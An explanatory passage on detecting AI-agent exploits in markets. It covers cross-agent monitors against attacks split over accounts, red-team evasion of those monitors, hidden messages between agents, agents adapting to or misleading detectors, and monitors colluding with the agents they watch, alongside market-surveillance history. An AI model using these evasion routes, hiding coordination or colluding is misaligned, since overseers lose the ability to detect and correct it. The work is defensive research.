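5. If the new request is fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has accumulated enough evidence from different accounts, the monitor passes the case to a second judge. This is also a language model. It reads the new request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the cluster, and allows or refuses the request.

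A cluster has enough evidence for review when its highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and enough of them individually exceed a lower threshold. Suppose the company refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and sends a cluster for review when its top five scores add up to more than 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, would all pass an ordinary monitor. But their scores add up to 2.25, so the second judge would look at them together.

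Clustering reduces the number of comparisons the search needs. With 10,000 earlier conversations, comparing every pair would take the same 50 million comparisons as before, and comparing only the new conversation with each earlier one would still take 10,000 per request. If the earlier conversations fall into 200 clusters, 200 comparisons are enough. The second judge, which needs more compute, runs on only a few cases, and for about 99 per cent of requests the whole process took hardly longer than the ordinary monitor.

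### How well it worked

To test the monitors, Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into records of harmless coding agents and web assistants. They used 50 attack tasks and drew five separate sets of harmless records. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 10 to 1 in one setting and 100 to 1 in the other (for instance, 27,200 to 272). Both monitors used a small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge.

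| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Per-agent | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-agent | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Per-agent | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-agent | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With the larger background, the cross-agent monitor could also reach 85 per cent recall while refusing 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations, compared with 9 per cent for the per-agent monitor.

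At that setting the cross-agent monitor was also faster. On one of the paper's measures of delay, 25.4 harmful steps went by before detection, compared with 37.2 for a per-agent monitor that caught 68.3 per cent of attacks. A missed attack counts with its full length, so a monitor can improve its score by catching more attacks as well as by catching them sooner.

Despite these gains, the cross-agent monitor still missed about a third of the attacks at the lower false positive rate. An attack also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the other accounts can continue. False positives matter more here than in a system that only raises alarms, because each one means refusing an innocent user. A false positive rate of 1.47 per cent means about 400 refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations.

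The more harmless conversations there are, the more often some of them land in the same cluster as an attack or form a suspicious-looking cluster of their own. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. They tested ratios up to a hundredfold, but a large provider's real ratio may be thousands of times higher. They suggest first filtering the traffic so that harmful conversations are not too rare in what remains, but that again requires some idea of where the harm will be.

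### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and the clusters, which a real attacker normally couldn't, and they could clear the monitor's memory.

Brown and colleagues found two main weaknesses in the monitor. Parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, so no cluster collected enough evidence for a prompt review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long, which raised the number of false alarms. In response, they had the monitor compare each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. They also had it remove duplicates and show the second judge only the most suspicious conversations.

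The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82 per cent) in which the testers tried to mislead the second judge. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within a single conversation.

The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards with prompts and need only one account. People who try to jailbreak a model rarely succeed the first time, and they tend to reuse variants of the same attempt even after they switch accounts, so the monitor had several versions to compare. It flagged harmful requests more often as evidence from other sessions accumulated, whereas a longer history within the same conversation stopped helping fairly early.

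This is a reason to think a monitor could detect unforeseen exploits. Someone looking for an unknown flaw also has to experiment, and failed experiments may leave more traces than the final exploit. In the marketplace, whoever discovered the rounding rule may first have tried odd refunds of many sizes from several accounts.

Brown and colleagues' monitor works when the parts of an attack leave enough repeated evidence with similar content. They say it does not solve the problem. Attackers who work hard to disguise their tasks, or who have strong jailbreaks, can still hide evidence and complete part of the work.

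### Hidden attacks are not the same as unforeseen ones

The experiment tests whether a monitor can find misuse that somebody has hidden by dividing it up. It provides less evidence about vulnerabilities that nobody anticipated, because Brown and colleagues told the monitor what category of misuse to look for. They gave the model that produced the suspicion scores instructions about computer misuse. They told the second judge to look for a coherent offensive workflow across sessions, and gave it examples of the kinds of steps involved. They also tuned the thresholds on held-out data for this kind of task.

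This is more than signature detection, because the monitor did not need a description of the particular flaw behind each exercise. But it was looking for a known kind of wrongdoing, and had to infer that several agents were planning it together. A monitor of unforeseen vulnerabilities may have to recognise a kind of wrongdoing that no existing rule covers.

In the rounding exploit, refund claims for single washers would probably land close together in the embedding, so the clustering would group 20,000 similar claims from a thousand accounts. But nothing in the claims suggests computer misuse, so each would have a suspicion score near zero. Their sum would stay low, and the second judge would never see the cluster.

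An operator could instead send a cluster for review when it grows unusually fast, whatever its scores. That would catch case B, but also the hardware shops whose courier now wants a separate label for each item. Agents add another source of innocent clusters, because thousands of customers may use the same product. If an update to a popular shopping agent makes it return items one at a time, the next day's records might look almost exactly like case B, with a thousand accounts doing the same new thing but no plan behind it.

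The second judge would then have to decide what the claims are for. Seeing the group helps, since it is harder to explain why a thousand buyers would each return washers one by one than why a single eccentric would. To distinguish a popular product from a coordinated scheme, the judge would also need to know who owns the agents and which software they run.

Brown and colleagues' method is also better at detecting attacks whose parts resemble each other. They argue that even disguised parts share subtle features because they serve the same overall goal, and their results suggest that this is often true of computer misuse. It may not be true of the agent that adds suppliers and the agent that approves payments, whose work is so different that their records could easily fall into different clusters. To catch them, a monitor would have to start from what the marketplace needs to protect and work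 out which sets of actions could together threaten it.

Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a stronger model would probably improve both monitors, but nobody has measured whether the gap between them would grow or shrink. The stronger model might recognize a disguised task from one conversation, which would make the memory less useful, or it might infer more from a cluster of weak clues, which would make the memory more useful.

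*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem with 26 attack scenarios, each divided among sessions. The scenarios contain 109 harmful messages in about 1,100 sessions, about 1,000 of which contain no attack. Each scenario covers at least two stages of an attack, so a detector can't succeed by monitoring only one session. But the scenarios come from a list of known attack types, so this benchmark too mainly measures how well detectors find hidden attacks.

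### Who can see the whole group?

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes two obstacles to detecting a dangerous computation. When one agent carries out every step, its monitor has access to all of them, and the only difficulty is working out what they do together. When the steps are split among agents with separate monitors, no monitor has enough information to work this out. A monitor that read every agent's context would remove the second obstacle but not the first, and that access may be hard to get if the agents belong to different parties with their own safety arrangements.

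*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes cases by what the deployer controls. If a company runs all the agents involved, it can join their records, because each message one agent sends is also received by another. The operator of the hypothetical marketplace cannot do this with its customers' agents, because it has every refund claim but not the conversations in which the owners instructed them.

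A monitor that sees everything in one marketplace may still miss an exploit. If the thousand agents of case B spread their extra claims evenly over ten marketplaces of the same size, each marketplace would receive only 500 extra claims a day. That is one standard deviation of the daily total even when honest agents vary independently.

The marketplaces could pool their records, but this would reduce their customers' privacy. A cryptographic method called secure multi-party computation could partly solve this problem by letting several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. For example, hospitals can use it to find their average recovery time without exchanging patient records. Ten marketplaces could in principle use it to add up the claims for each bank account. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues caution that it is unclear how to apply such methods to agents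 that communicate in free text, so the methods may be better suited to calculating totals than to making the judgements a language model would make.

Even a monitor that sees everything may miss some coordination. Two agents that share a secret key can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and for some methods it has been proved that no observer without the key can tell this text from ordinary text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an attempt to destroy such messages by paraphrasing everything that agents said to each other while writing small programs. Paraphrasing reduced the number of fully successful attempts at the programming task from 15 out of 50 to only 3 or 4, and some capacity for hidden messages remained.

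Because hiding messages does not hide the actions that follow from them, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend looking for the consequences of covert coordination instead of the communication itself. They also mention NARCBench, a test by Rose and colleagues for monitors that examine the inner workings of models and combine signs of deception from several agents. A company can use such monitors on its own agents, but the marketplace cannot use them on its customers' agents because it has no access to the inner workings of their models.

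Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want limits on the environment that bound the damage from coordination no monitor can detect. The marketplace could cap its daily refunds on orders below a dollar and have a person approve any beyond the cap. A $50 cap would cut the largest possible loss in case B from $200 a day to $50, without anyone having to find the thousand agents. But the operator would have to think of capping small refunds in advance, and honest buyers of washers would sometimes have to wait for theirs.

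## What happens when agents adapt to the monitor?

Agents' behavior changes even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor. Companies replace the models behind them, owners give them new tasks, and customers buy different things in December than in June. A monitor that learned what is normal in spring may be badly wrong by autumn. Within a week, the model that CrowdStrike tested became noticeably less reliable at closing alerts.

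### How often to retrain

Suppose the marketplace's monitor keeps a running average of each agent's daily refund claims, and raises an alarm when a day's count is more than 15 (three standard deviations) above it. After each day the monitor updates the average:

new average = old average + *a* × (today's count − old average).

A fast monitor uses *a* = 0.1 and a slow one uses *a* = 0.01.

An update to popular shopping software raises every honest agent's claims from 15 to 25 a day. Meanwhile, one agent that learns from its own results finds that returning washers one at a time pays slightly better, so its daily count rises by one claim every ten days. It isn't hiding anything. The table ignores the small random error in the averages.

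| | Fast monitor | Slow monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on the day of the honest update | 1,590 | 1,590 |
| False alarms a day, one week later | 205 | 1,280 |
| False alarms a day, one month later | 18 | 640 |
| Daily chance of flagging the creeping exploit after a year | 0.3% | 15% |

The fast monitor adjusts to the update within a month. But the exploit barely registers, because the monitor's average rises almost as quickly as the claims do. By the end of the year the agent files about 36 extra claims a day, and the monitor treats this as normal for that agent. The slow monitor would probably flag the exploit within the year, but its operator gets hundreds of false alarms a day for more than a month after every popular software update.

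An operator can run both and investigate any agent whose fast average has moved well away from its slow one. It helps to know which software each agent runs, because if every agent with the same software changed on the same day, one investigation can explain thousands of alarms. An agent that drifts alone needs its own investigation. The operator still has to investigate a shared change, because the update may have caused all those agents to start using the rounding rule.

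Retraining can also teach a monitor to treat an exploit already under way as normal, and a detector such as TraceAegis would never stop making that mistake. Invariants such as "refunds never exceed payments" hold up better because they don't depend on which model an agent runs on, though this one would no longer work if the marketplace started giving goodwill credits.

### The inspection game

Other agents change their behavior because of the monitor. An owner who loses money when their agent sets off alarms will give it different instructions, and an agent that learns from rewards will avoid whatever brought a penalty. This can be useful, since the monitor doesn't have to catch exploits that it deters.

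Game theorists study the problem as an inspection game. Suppose an exploit gains an agent *g* if nobody notices and costs it *L* if somebody does, and let *p* be the chance of getting caught. On average the exploit earns

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*,

which is zero or less when

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the gain is $100 and the loss $900, the exploit stops being profitable on average once the chance of getting caught reaches 10 per cent. If the loss is only $10, the chance has to reach about 91 per cent.

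The operator also has to choose how often to inspect, because inspections cost money. Suppose an inspection costs $5 and always prevents a $100 loss when the agent is exploiting the system. If all agents behave well, the operator saves money by not inspecting, but exploiting then becomes profitable again. With the $900 penalty, neither side gains by changing its behaviour when the operator inspects 10 per cent of agents and 5 per cent of agents exploit the system. An inspection then prevents $5 of losses on average, which equals its cost. A harsher penalty would let the operator inspect less often, but 5 per cent of agents would still exploit the system.

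The operator does much better if it can commit in advance to random inspections. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 10 per cent of agents at random, and does so, agents have no reason to exploit and the operator pays about 50 cents per agent. Without the commitment, inspections and losses together cost $5 per agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a family of models with this form, called security games, in which the defender commits to a random pattern of checks and the attacker then chooses the best response. Los Angeles International Airport used one, called ARMOR, to plan its security.

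These figures assume that an inspection always finds the exploit. A monitor that recognises only half of the exploits it inspects would have to inspect 20 per cent of agents to get the same result. With the $10 penalty, it could inspect every agent and still not deter anyone.

False alarms weaken deterrence too. If honest agents suffer the same penalty with probability *f*, honesty is no longer free, and the condition becomes

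*p* ≥ (*g* + *fL*) / (*g* + *L*).

If 5 per cent of honest agents each lose $900 by mistake, the required chance of catching an exploiting agent rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent.

Deterrence is attractive when vulnerabilities are unforeseen, because the operator doesn't need to know the flaw. Agents, or their owners, just need to expect that odd behaviour may lead to an audit. But deterrence only works on an agent that weighs this risk. It doesn't stop one that uses the rounding rule without realising anything is wrong, or one that an outsider has hijacked.

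Some experimental evidence supports the idea that penalties change what programs learn. Idowu and colleagues describe work by Chica and colleagues on simulated pricing programs that had learned to keep prices high without any agreement. Chica's team penalized any program whose price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and nearly disappeared when it was large. However, the penalty was automatic, so detection was certain. The experiment doesn't test how programs respond to a one-in-ten chance of being caught.

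### Disposable accounts

An owner might lose $10, as in the inspection game, if the worst penalty is a closed account and a new one costs $10. Even if a monitor caught half of all attempts, the owner would make an average profit of $45 per account and could keep opening new ones. If getting caught meant losing $900 instead, the owner would lose an average of $400 per account under the same monitor.

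Developers can give software a new identity unusually easily. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer whose model has been penalised could change its parameters by 1 per cent and deploy it under a new name with a clean reputation. Nobody has agreed how much a program must change before it counts as a different agent.

Tomašev and colleagues would avoid that question by tying each agent to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create. They also suggest that an agent deposit a bond before it takes on high-stakes work, and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer confirms malicious or negligent conduct. The inspection game gives the size of the bond. Rearranging the condition above,

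*L* ≥ *g*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

Suppose the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of catching an exploiting agent on any day. In case A, where one agent can gain $200 a day, the bond would have to be $19,800. In case B, where each agent can gain only 20 cents a day, a bond of about $20 would be enough. Dividing an exploit among a thousand agents makes it much harder to detect, but then a small bond on every account can make the exploit unprofitable.

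Bonds for 10,000 agents would tie up $200,000, which would be hardest on poorer owners. Bonds also can't stop an exploit whose gain is far larger than any bond an honest owner would accept.

### What it costs to look normal

An agent that isn't deterred by the monitor may try to look like an honest one. But many exploits are profitable only because they involve unusual behaviour, so an agent that gives up that behaviour also loses some of the profit.

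Wang and Wellman, in *Market Manipulation* (2020), tested this in a simulated financial market. Their manipulator bought shares, created a false impression of demand to push the price up, and then sold. A neural network acting as the regulator learned to tell the manipulator's orders from those of a market maker, a legitimate trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. A second network then learned to make the manipulator's orders resemble the market maker's while changing them as little as possible. They retrained the first network on the altered orders, let the manipulator adapt again, and repeated this for three rounds.

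They also put the altered orders back into the simulated market to measure how much those orders still moved the price. In the table, a value of 1 means the same effect as the original manipulation.

| Version of the manipulator | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after the detector's retraining | Effect on the price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 1 | 411 |
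| First adaptation | 0.59% | 100% | 0.50 | 362 |
| Second adaptation | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 310 |
| Third adaptation | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 303 |

In every round, the manipulator evaded the existing detector almost completely, so by detection rates alone the monitor failed until someone retrained it. But the manipulation lost half its effect in the first round and more than three quarters by the third. The honest market maker scored 0.15 on the same measure, which counts any negative effect as zero, so the third version affected the price little more than honest trading did. Its profit had also fallen to roughly what the trader would have made from the same trades without manipulation (324).

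A monitor can limit harm even when it detects nothing. In case A, an agent that wanted to pass for an ordinary customer would have to cut its claims from 20,000 a day to about 20, and its gain would fall from $200 a day to 20 cents. The monitor would have prevented 99.9 per cent of the loss without raising an alarm. To make $200 a day again, the agent's owner would need a thousand accounts, which is case B, and would have to pay for them.

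Adapting also takes work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues mention a version of game theory by Halpern and Pass that counts the cost of computing a strategy. If an agent must spend *c* to find a profitable disguise, whether or not the disguise works, deterrence requires only *p* ≥ (*g* − *c*) / (*g* + *L*). With a $100 gain, a $10 penalty and a $50 search, the required chance of getting caught drops from 91 to 45 per cent. More capable agents will probably search more cheaply.

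The experiment has limits, some of which Wang and Wellman acknowledge. The results depend on how they built the simulation, and a cleverer manipulator might remain more effective. Their detector also had an easier task than a real regulator would. It had to separate one kind of manipulation from one kind of honest trader, and after each round the researchers gave it labelled examples of the latest disguise, which a regulator would first have to find. A newer simulation by Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, illustrates how catching adapted strategies can bring false alarms. A learned detector caught all 2,400 simulated runs that the researchers tested but also flagged 15 per cent of a large legitimate trader's sessions.

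The argument is weakest for exploits that already look normal. If a flaw lets an agent take a large sum in a single ordinary transaction, the agent doesn't have to give up anything to evade the monitor.

### Secret and changing alarm criteria

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A claim count helps detect exploits while nobody knows that the monitor uses it. Once owners know that the alarm goes off above 30 claims a day, an exploiting agent can file 30 every day, and the count no longer distinguishes that agent from a busy honest customer.

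This is why Tomašev and colleagues want hidden and changing criteria, modeled on financial audits. They would also give no agent any information about the monitoring systems or the market's internal design.

A monitor can limit what adapting agents gain by making its threshold unpredictable. Suppose the marketplace replaces a fixed threshold of 30 claims a day with one drawn at random each day from between 20 and 40, and an agent over the threshold loses that day's gains. An agent that files 30 claims now gets caught half the time. Its best choice is to file only 20, which cuts its gain by a third. But because the threshold is sometimes low, the average number of honest agents flagged each day rises from about 13 to about 208.

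The operator could publish the range and keep only the day's draw secret, and the calculation would give the same result. Random inspections also work this way, since the announced rate deters people who don't know whether they will be picked. Secrecy about the rules themselves is harder to justify. The owner of the hardware shops' buying agent may see its refunds held every night and have no way of learning that separate labels are the cause, so the owner can't correct the problem or contest the decision. Outsiders can't check whether the monitor mostly burdens small businesses, and an operator that wanted to get rid of an awkward customer could blame a secret criterion. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh sanctions can make agents so cautious that they avoid legitimate cooperation. This seems more likely when owners can't tell where the limits are.

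Idowu and colleagues note that agents may infer a monitor's secret rules through repeated interactions, especially if they can read their own logs. Changing the rules slows this down, but the operator has to remeasure the false positive rate each time. The operator can test the new rules on old records, but the agents may have changed since then.

Some secrecy may still help against unforeseen exploits, because every score has blind spots, and an owner who knew exactly what the monitor measured could look for flaws that fall into one. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what agents may not do, the penalties and the appeals process, but keep the measurements secret from agents and let an independent auditor see them. Idowu and colleagues recommend periodic outside review in any case, and say that the team that tunes the agents for performance should not set the thresholds for detecting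 collusion.

### The monitor as a weak point

A monitor built on a language model can itself go wrong in ways that a formula can't.

Agents might mislead the monitor, for example by giving a false reason for a refund. Brown and colleagues' testers tried to mislead the cross-agent monitor's second judge, but the monitor still caught most of their attempts. Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which AI judges would decide whether agents had fulfilled their contracts. They want independent bodies to provide the judges, and strict tests of the judges' performance. They also want to protect the human overseers, whom groups of agents might manipulate or overload with information.

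The operator can reduce the danger by relying on facts the marketplace itself recorded, such as prices and payments, and treating an agent's explanation as a claim to check. An invariant on refunds, for example, depends only on the recorded amounts, so an agent's explanation can't change the result. Reports from other agents need the same caution. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying agents for tips about collusion, but warn that agents might file false reports against their competitors and that checking the reports could overwhelm the system.

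A monitor can also share blind spots with the agents it watches. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of exploits as wrong when somebody describes them to it, and that the monitor and the marketplace's agents all run on this model. If the agents mean well, they will refuse to take part in the exploits they recognise, so the ones they commit will come from the other 5 per cent. If the monitor judges those cases exactly as the agents did, it will miss all of them, despite the model's 95 per cent score in the test.

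Real monitors should do better than this, because they have different instructions and more information. An agent returning washers may consider only its owner's order, while the monitor has the refund policy and has been told to look for abuse. Still, a test on a general collection of exploits may greatly overstate how well a monitor detects exploits by copies of itself.

Using a different model for the monitor than for the agents helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues say their layered design depends on its layers failing in largely unrelated ways. Models from different companies may meet this condition only partly, since they learn from much of the same text. Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating the overseers, so that no one set of weaknesses stays in place for long.

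### Would the monitor collude with the agents?

Some researchers worry that a capable monitor might notice an exploit and choose to let it pass, which would be worse than failing to notice it.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect this from very capable systems. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a few children who govern a city of sociopaths by rewarding anyone who informs on a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the treasure that funds the rewards. On this view, rewarding AI systems for reporting one another works while people control the rewards, but fails once the systems can seize them, which is when reporting matters most.

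They also see a dilemma in choosing the monitor, which has to be clever enough to understand every trick the other systems might use, yet limited enough that nobody needs to worry about its own loyalty. They suspect that adding more AIs just makes the arrangement so complicated that people can no longer see where it would fail. Even if the monitor catches an AI cheating, people still have to know what to do next.

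Eric Drexler reached the opposite conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He accepted that each system might be untrustworthy and listed conditions that would make collusion among them hard. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and added limits on communication to the list.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
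|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one refuses to take part | The others can carry on | The plan fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different, or opposed |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, mostly unobserved |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Shared | Not shared |

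Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. People who want reliable answers will naturally ask several different systems, have others criticise the results, and give each one only the information its task requires. He applies the same argument to monitoring, saying that AI systems could watch the plans and actions of equally capable systems and warn of problems, and that collusion would not necessarily make this monitoring fail.

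Adding more monitors helps only if they decide independently. Suppose each monitor would join a plot with probability 90 per cent, and a single refusal exposes it. With ten independent monitors, the plot succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and with fifty, only 0.5 per cent. But fifty copies of one model, given the same information, may all make the same decision, in which case the plot succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents, and more varied algorithms, reduced collusion among language-model agents. This supports Drexler for present systems in that setting, but it doesn't show what far more capable systems would do.

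False alarms are a problem here too. If each of fifty monitors independently raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, about 40 per cent of harmless cases will set off at least one alarm. People would soon learn to ignore an alarm from only one monitor, but Drexler's scheme depends on such alarms.

Someone who sides with Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that different aims are not enough to prevent collusion. Two systems that want different things may both prefer sharing the gains to keeping each other in check, and if they are clever enough, each may work out that the other sees it the same way. Drexler anticipates a version of this objection and answers that systems that clever would also work out that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of exposing them, so they would see that a plot was risky.

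Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides picturing different systems. Soares and Yudkowsky picture people asking AIs with long-term goals of their own to help build an aligned superintelligence. If the AIs succeeded, they would permanently lose their chance to achieve those goals, so they have every reason to conspire. Drexler pictures systems that answer one question at a time and have no stake in the next. He argues only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so many careless ones could still fail. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that humanity would get such an arrangement right on the first try, with no chance to learn from mistakes.

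That objection carries much less weight in a marketplace, where the operator can learn from mistakes. If a monitor fails to flag the rounding exploit, the operator loses some money, and an audit may later reveal the failure. The monitor also has no obvious reason to help strangers' agents collect fractions of a cent. For present systems, the shared blind spot seems the more pressing worry, since it requires no motive.

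Drexler's conditions are still a useful checklist, but one of them is hard for a cross-agent monitor to meet. He would have each system judge a case with no memory of earlier ones, because repeated dealings make collusion easier. But a monitor needs some record of earlier cases to catch an exploit like case B. The operator could keep that record in an ordinary database, have a fresh copy of the model judge each cluster, and let that copy return only a score and a short explanation to people outside the market. No copy of the model would then deal with the same agents twice.

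## What has surveillance of markets and blockchains caught and missed?

Financial markets and public blockchains are the closest thing to a long-running test of whether monitors can detect exploits of unforeseen vulnerabilities. Programs do much of the trading on both, the records are detailed, and anyone who finds a flaw can make a lot of money from it. The flaws were often unknown until someone exploited them. The monitors have mostly been fixed rules, simple statistics and human investigators, so this history is better evidence about records and response times than about what a strong AI could recognise.

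### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US share trading. The CFTC regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In New York time, the main events were:

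- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:41 p.m.** High-speed trading programs that had bought many of these contracts began to sell them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
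- **2:45:28 p.m.** The futures price had fallen by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.
- **2:45 to 3:00 p.m.** Many firms' programs had paused because prices were moving so strangely, which left few serious offers for individual shares. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

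The fund's sale was lawful, and a monitor that checked each program separately would have had little to report. A monitor that watched the whole market could also have been misled by the high trading volume. High volume usually means that buyers are easy to find, but on that day much of it came from programs passing the same contracts back and forth. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official report's lessons, including a warning that volume is not a reliable measure of how easily people can trade.

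Investigators had excellent records and still needed months to explain those few minutes. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after twelve days, according to a statement by the chairmen of both agencies (CFTC, 2010). Compliance Week reported that the findings ran to 151 pages. They contained no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but the staff were still pursuing six main lines of inquiry. The final report came out on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

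### Why charges against Navinder Sarao came only in 2015

In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, of manipulating the same futures contract for years. They said he had placed large orders he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which gives other traders a false impression of supply or demand. The CFTC said that on the day of the crash, his orders at times made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

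The exchange had a record of Sarao's orders, so a lack of data did not cause the delay. It had already questioned some of the orders and, according to the criminal complaint, wrote to him on the day of the crash to remind him that orders had to be genuine. But the 2010 inquiry was meant to explain a sudden fall in prices, not to look for spoofing, and Congress did not ban spoofing by name until that July. A whistleblower who had studied the trading data later pointed the CFTC towards Sarao.

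It is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash, since he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall. The case is encouraging for AI monitors in one respect, because the evidence was in the log and one patient person found it there. A capable AI might have searched the same records in days, if somebody had asked it to look beyond the crash itself.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

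In 2010, each exchange kept its own records, which made it slow to follow a trader from one market to another. In 2012, the SEC adopted a rule that required exchanges to build a common record, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects information about customers and orders across all US share markets. According to the SEC, it tracks each order from its creation through any routing or change to its execution or cancellation. A cross-agent monitor needs this kind of record because it includes cancelled orders and shows which customer placed them.

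However, the trail would have helped only partly in 2010. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not have included the fund's sale or Sarao's orders. Brokers also have until the next morning to report, so regulators can use the trail to reconstruct a crash but not to stop one.

The audit trail is expensive to keep. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost $55.8 million a year, while the budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) of CAT LLC, the company that runs the trail, puts planned expenses for 2026 at about $156 million. Most of the cost is for things other than analysis, such as cloud hosting, which alone comes to $18.7 million a quarter from the second quarter on in the revised CAT LLC budget (2026).

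Part of the saving comes from keeping less data. According to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), the SEC decided in March 2026 to let the operators delete data older than three years, take longer to process new data, and stop some reports. In May 2013, under a three-year limit, an operator could have deleted the records of the flash crash, almost two years before the charges against Sarao. Deleting old data therefore limits the searches most likely to find an exploit that nobody recognised at the time.

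Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that the SEC is considering paying for the trail and running it directly, though probably not before late 2027. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had won a lawsuit over the existing funding.

There is little public evidence about machine learning in market surveillance. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, has described using deep learning to look for manipulation. But regulators cannot easily measure what share of manipulation such a system misses, because nobody has a list of the undetected cases. Simulated markets such as Wang and Wellman's avoid this problem, but they cannot show how a detector would perform on real traders.

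### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause in the futures market worked before anyone knew why the price was falling. A circuit breaker like this one stops or limits trading when prices move too far. It suits unforeseen problems well because it can work without anyone identifying a suspect, a motive or the flaw.

Within weeks, US exchanges extended the idea by pausing trading in a large company's shares after a 10 per cent move within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with limits on how far from the recent price anyone can trade. The whole market also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes it until the next day.

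The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, when investors were reacting to the pandemic. All four halts would be false alarms for an exploit detector, but each lasted only 15 minutes. Many small pauses can do more harm. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in single shares and funds made it hard to value related investments.

A known threshold can also change how people behave. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days, two of which it had cut short. Many observers blamed investors for rushing to sell before the market reached the threshold. Hiding the threshold might prevent such a rush, but it would be unfair, as any secret rule is.

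Circuit breakers miss anything that happens slowly. Sarao reportedly made tens of millions of dollars over several years, mostly while the market as a whole moved normally. The thousand agents in case B would never trip a circuit breaker either.

### A ledger that anyone can read

Access is much less of a problem on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding transactions in batches called blocks. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, anyone can publish a smart contract, which is a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of exchanges, lenders and other services that run on these contracts. Anyone can read the contracts' compiled code and all past transactions. A monitor may be unable to identify an account's owner, but it can track nearly everything the account does.

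In November 2025, according to Anthropic, an attacker took more than $120 million from users of the trading service Balancer by exploiting the direction in which its contract rounded. This flaw was of the same type as the one in the invented marketplace.

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on decentralized finance (DeFi), covers 181 incidents on two blockchains between April 2018 and April 2022, which together cost at least $3.24 billion. Attackers often publish a contract of their own and only later use it for the theft. Until then, anybody can read the code and try to work out what it is for. Zhou and colleagues found that 103 attacks, or 56 per cent, left defenders some time to act.

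The time was usually short. For attacks on a service's financial design, it averaged one hour, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours. Since the time cannot be negative, a spread that large means that a few long times raised the average and most were well under an hour.

Few defenders reacted quickly enough to use even a longer gap. Of the 87 attacked services that had an emergency pause, 51 used it within 48 hours of the start of the attack, 25 within six hours, and one within the first hour. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the services had no detection system able to respond in time. In their statistical model, faster reactions were associated with less harm, although they caution that the sample was small.

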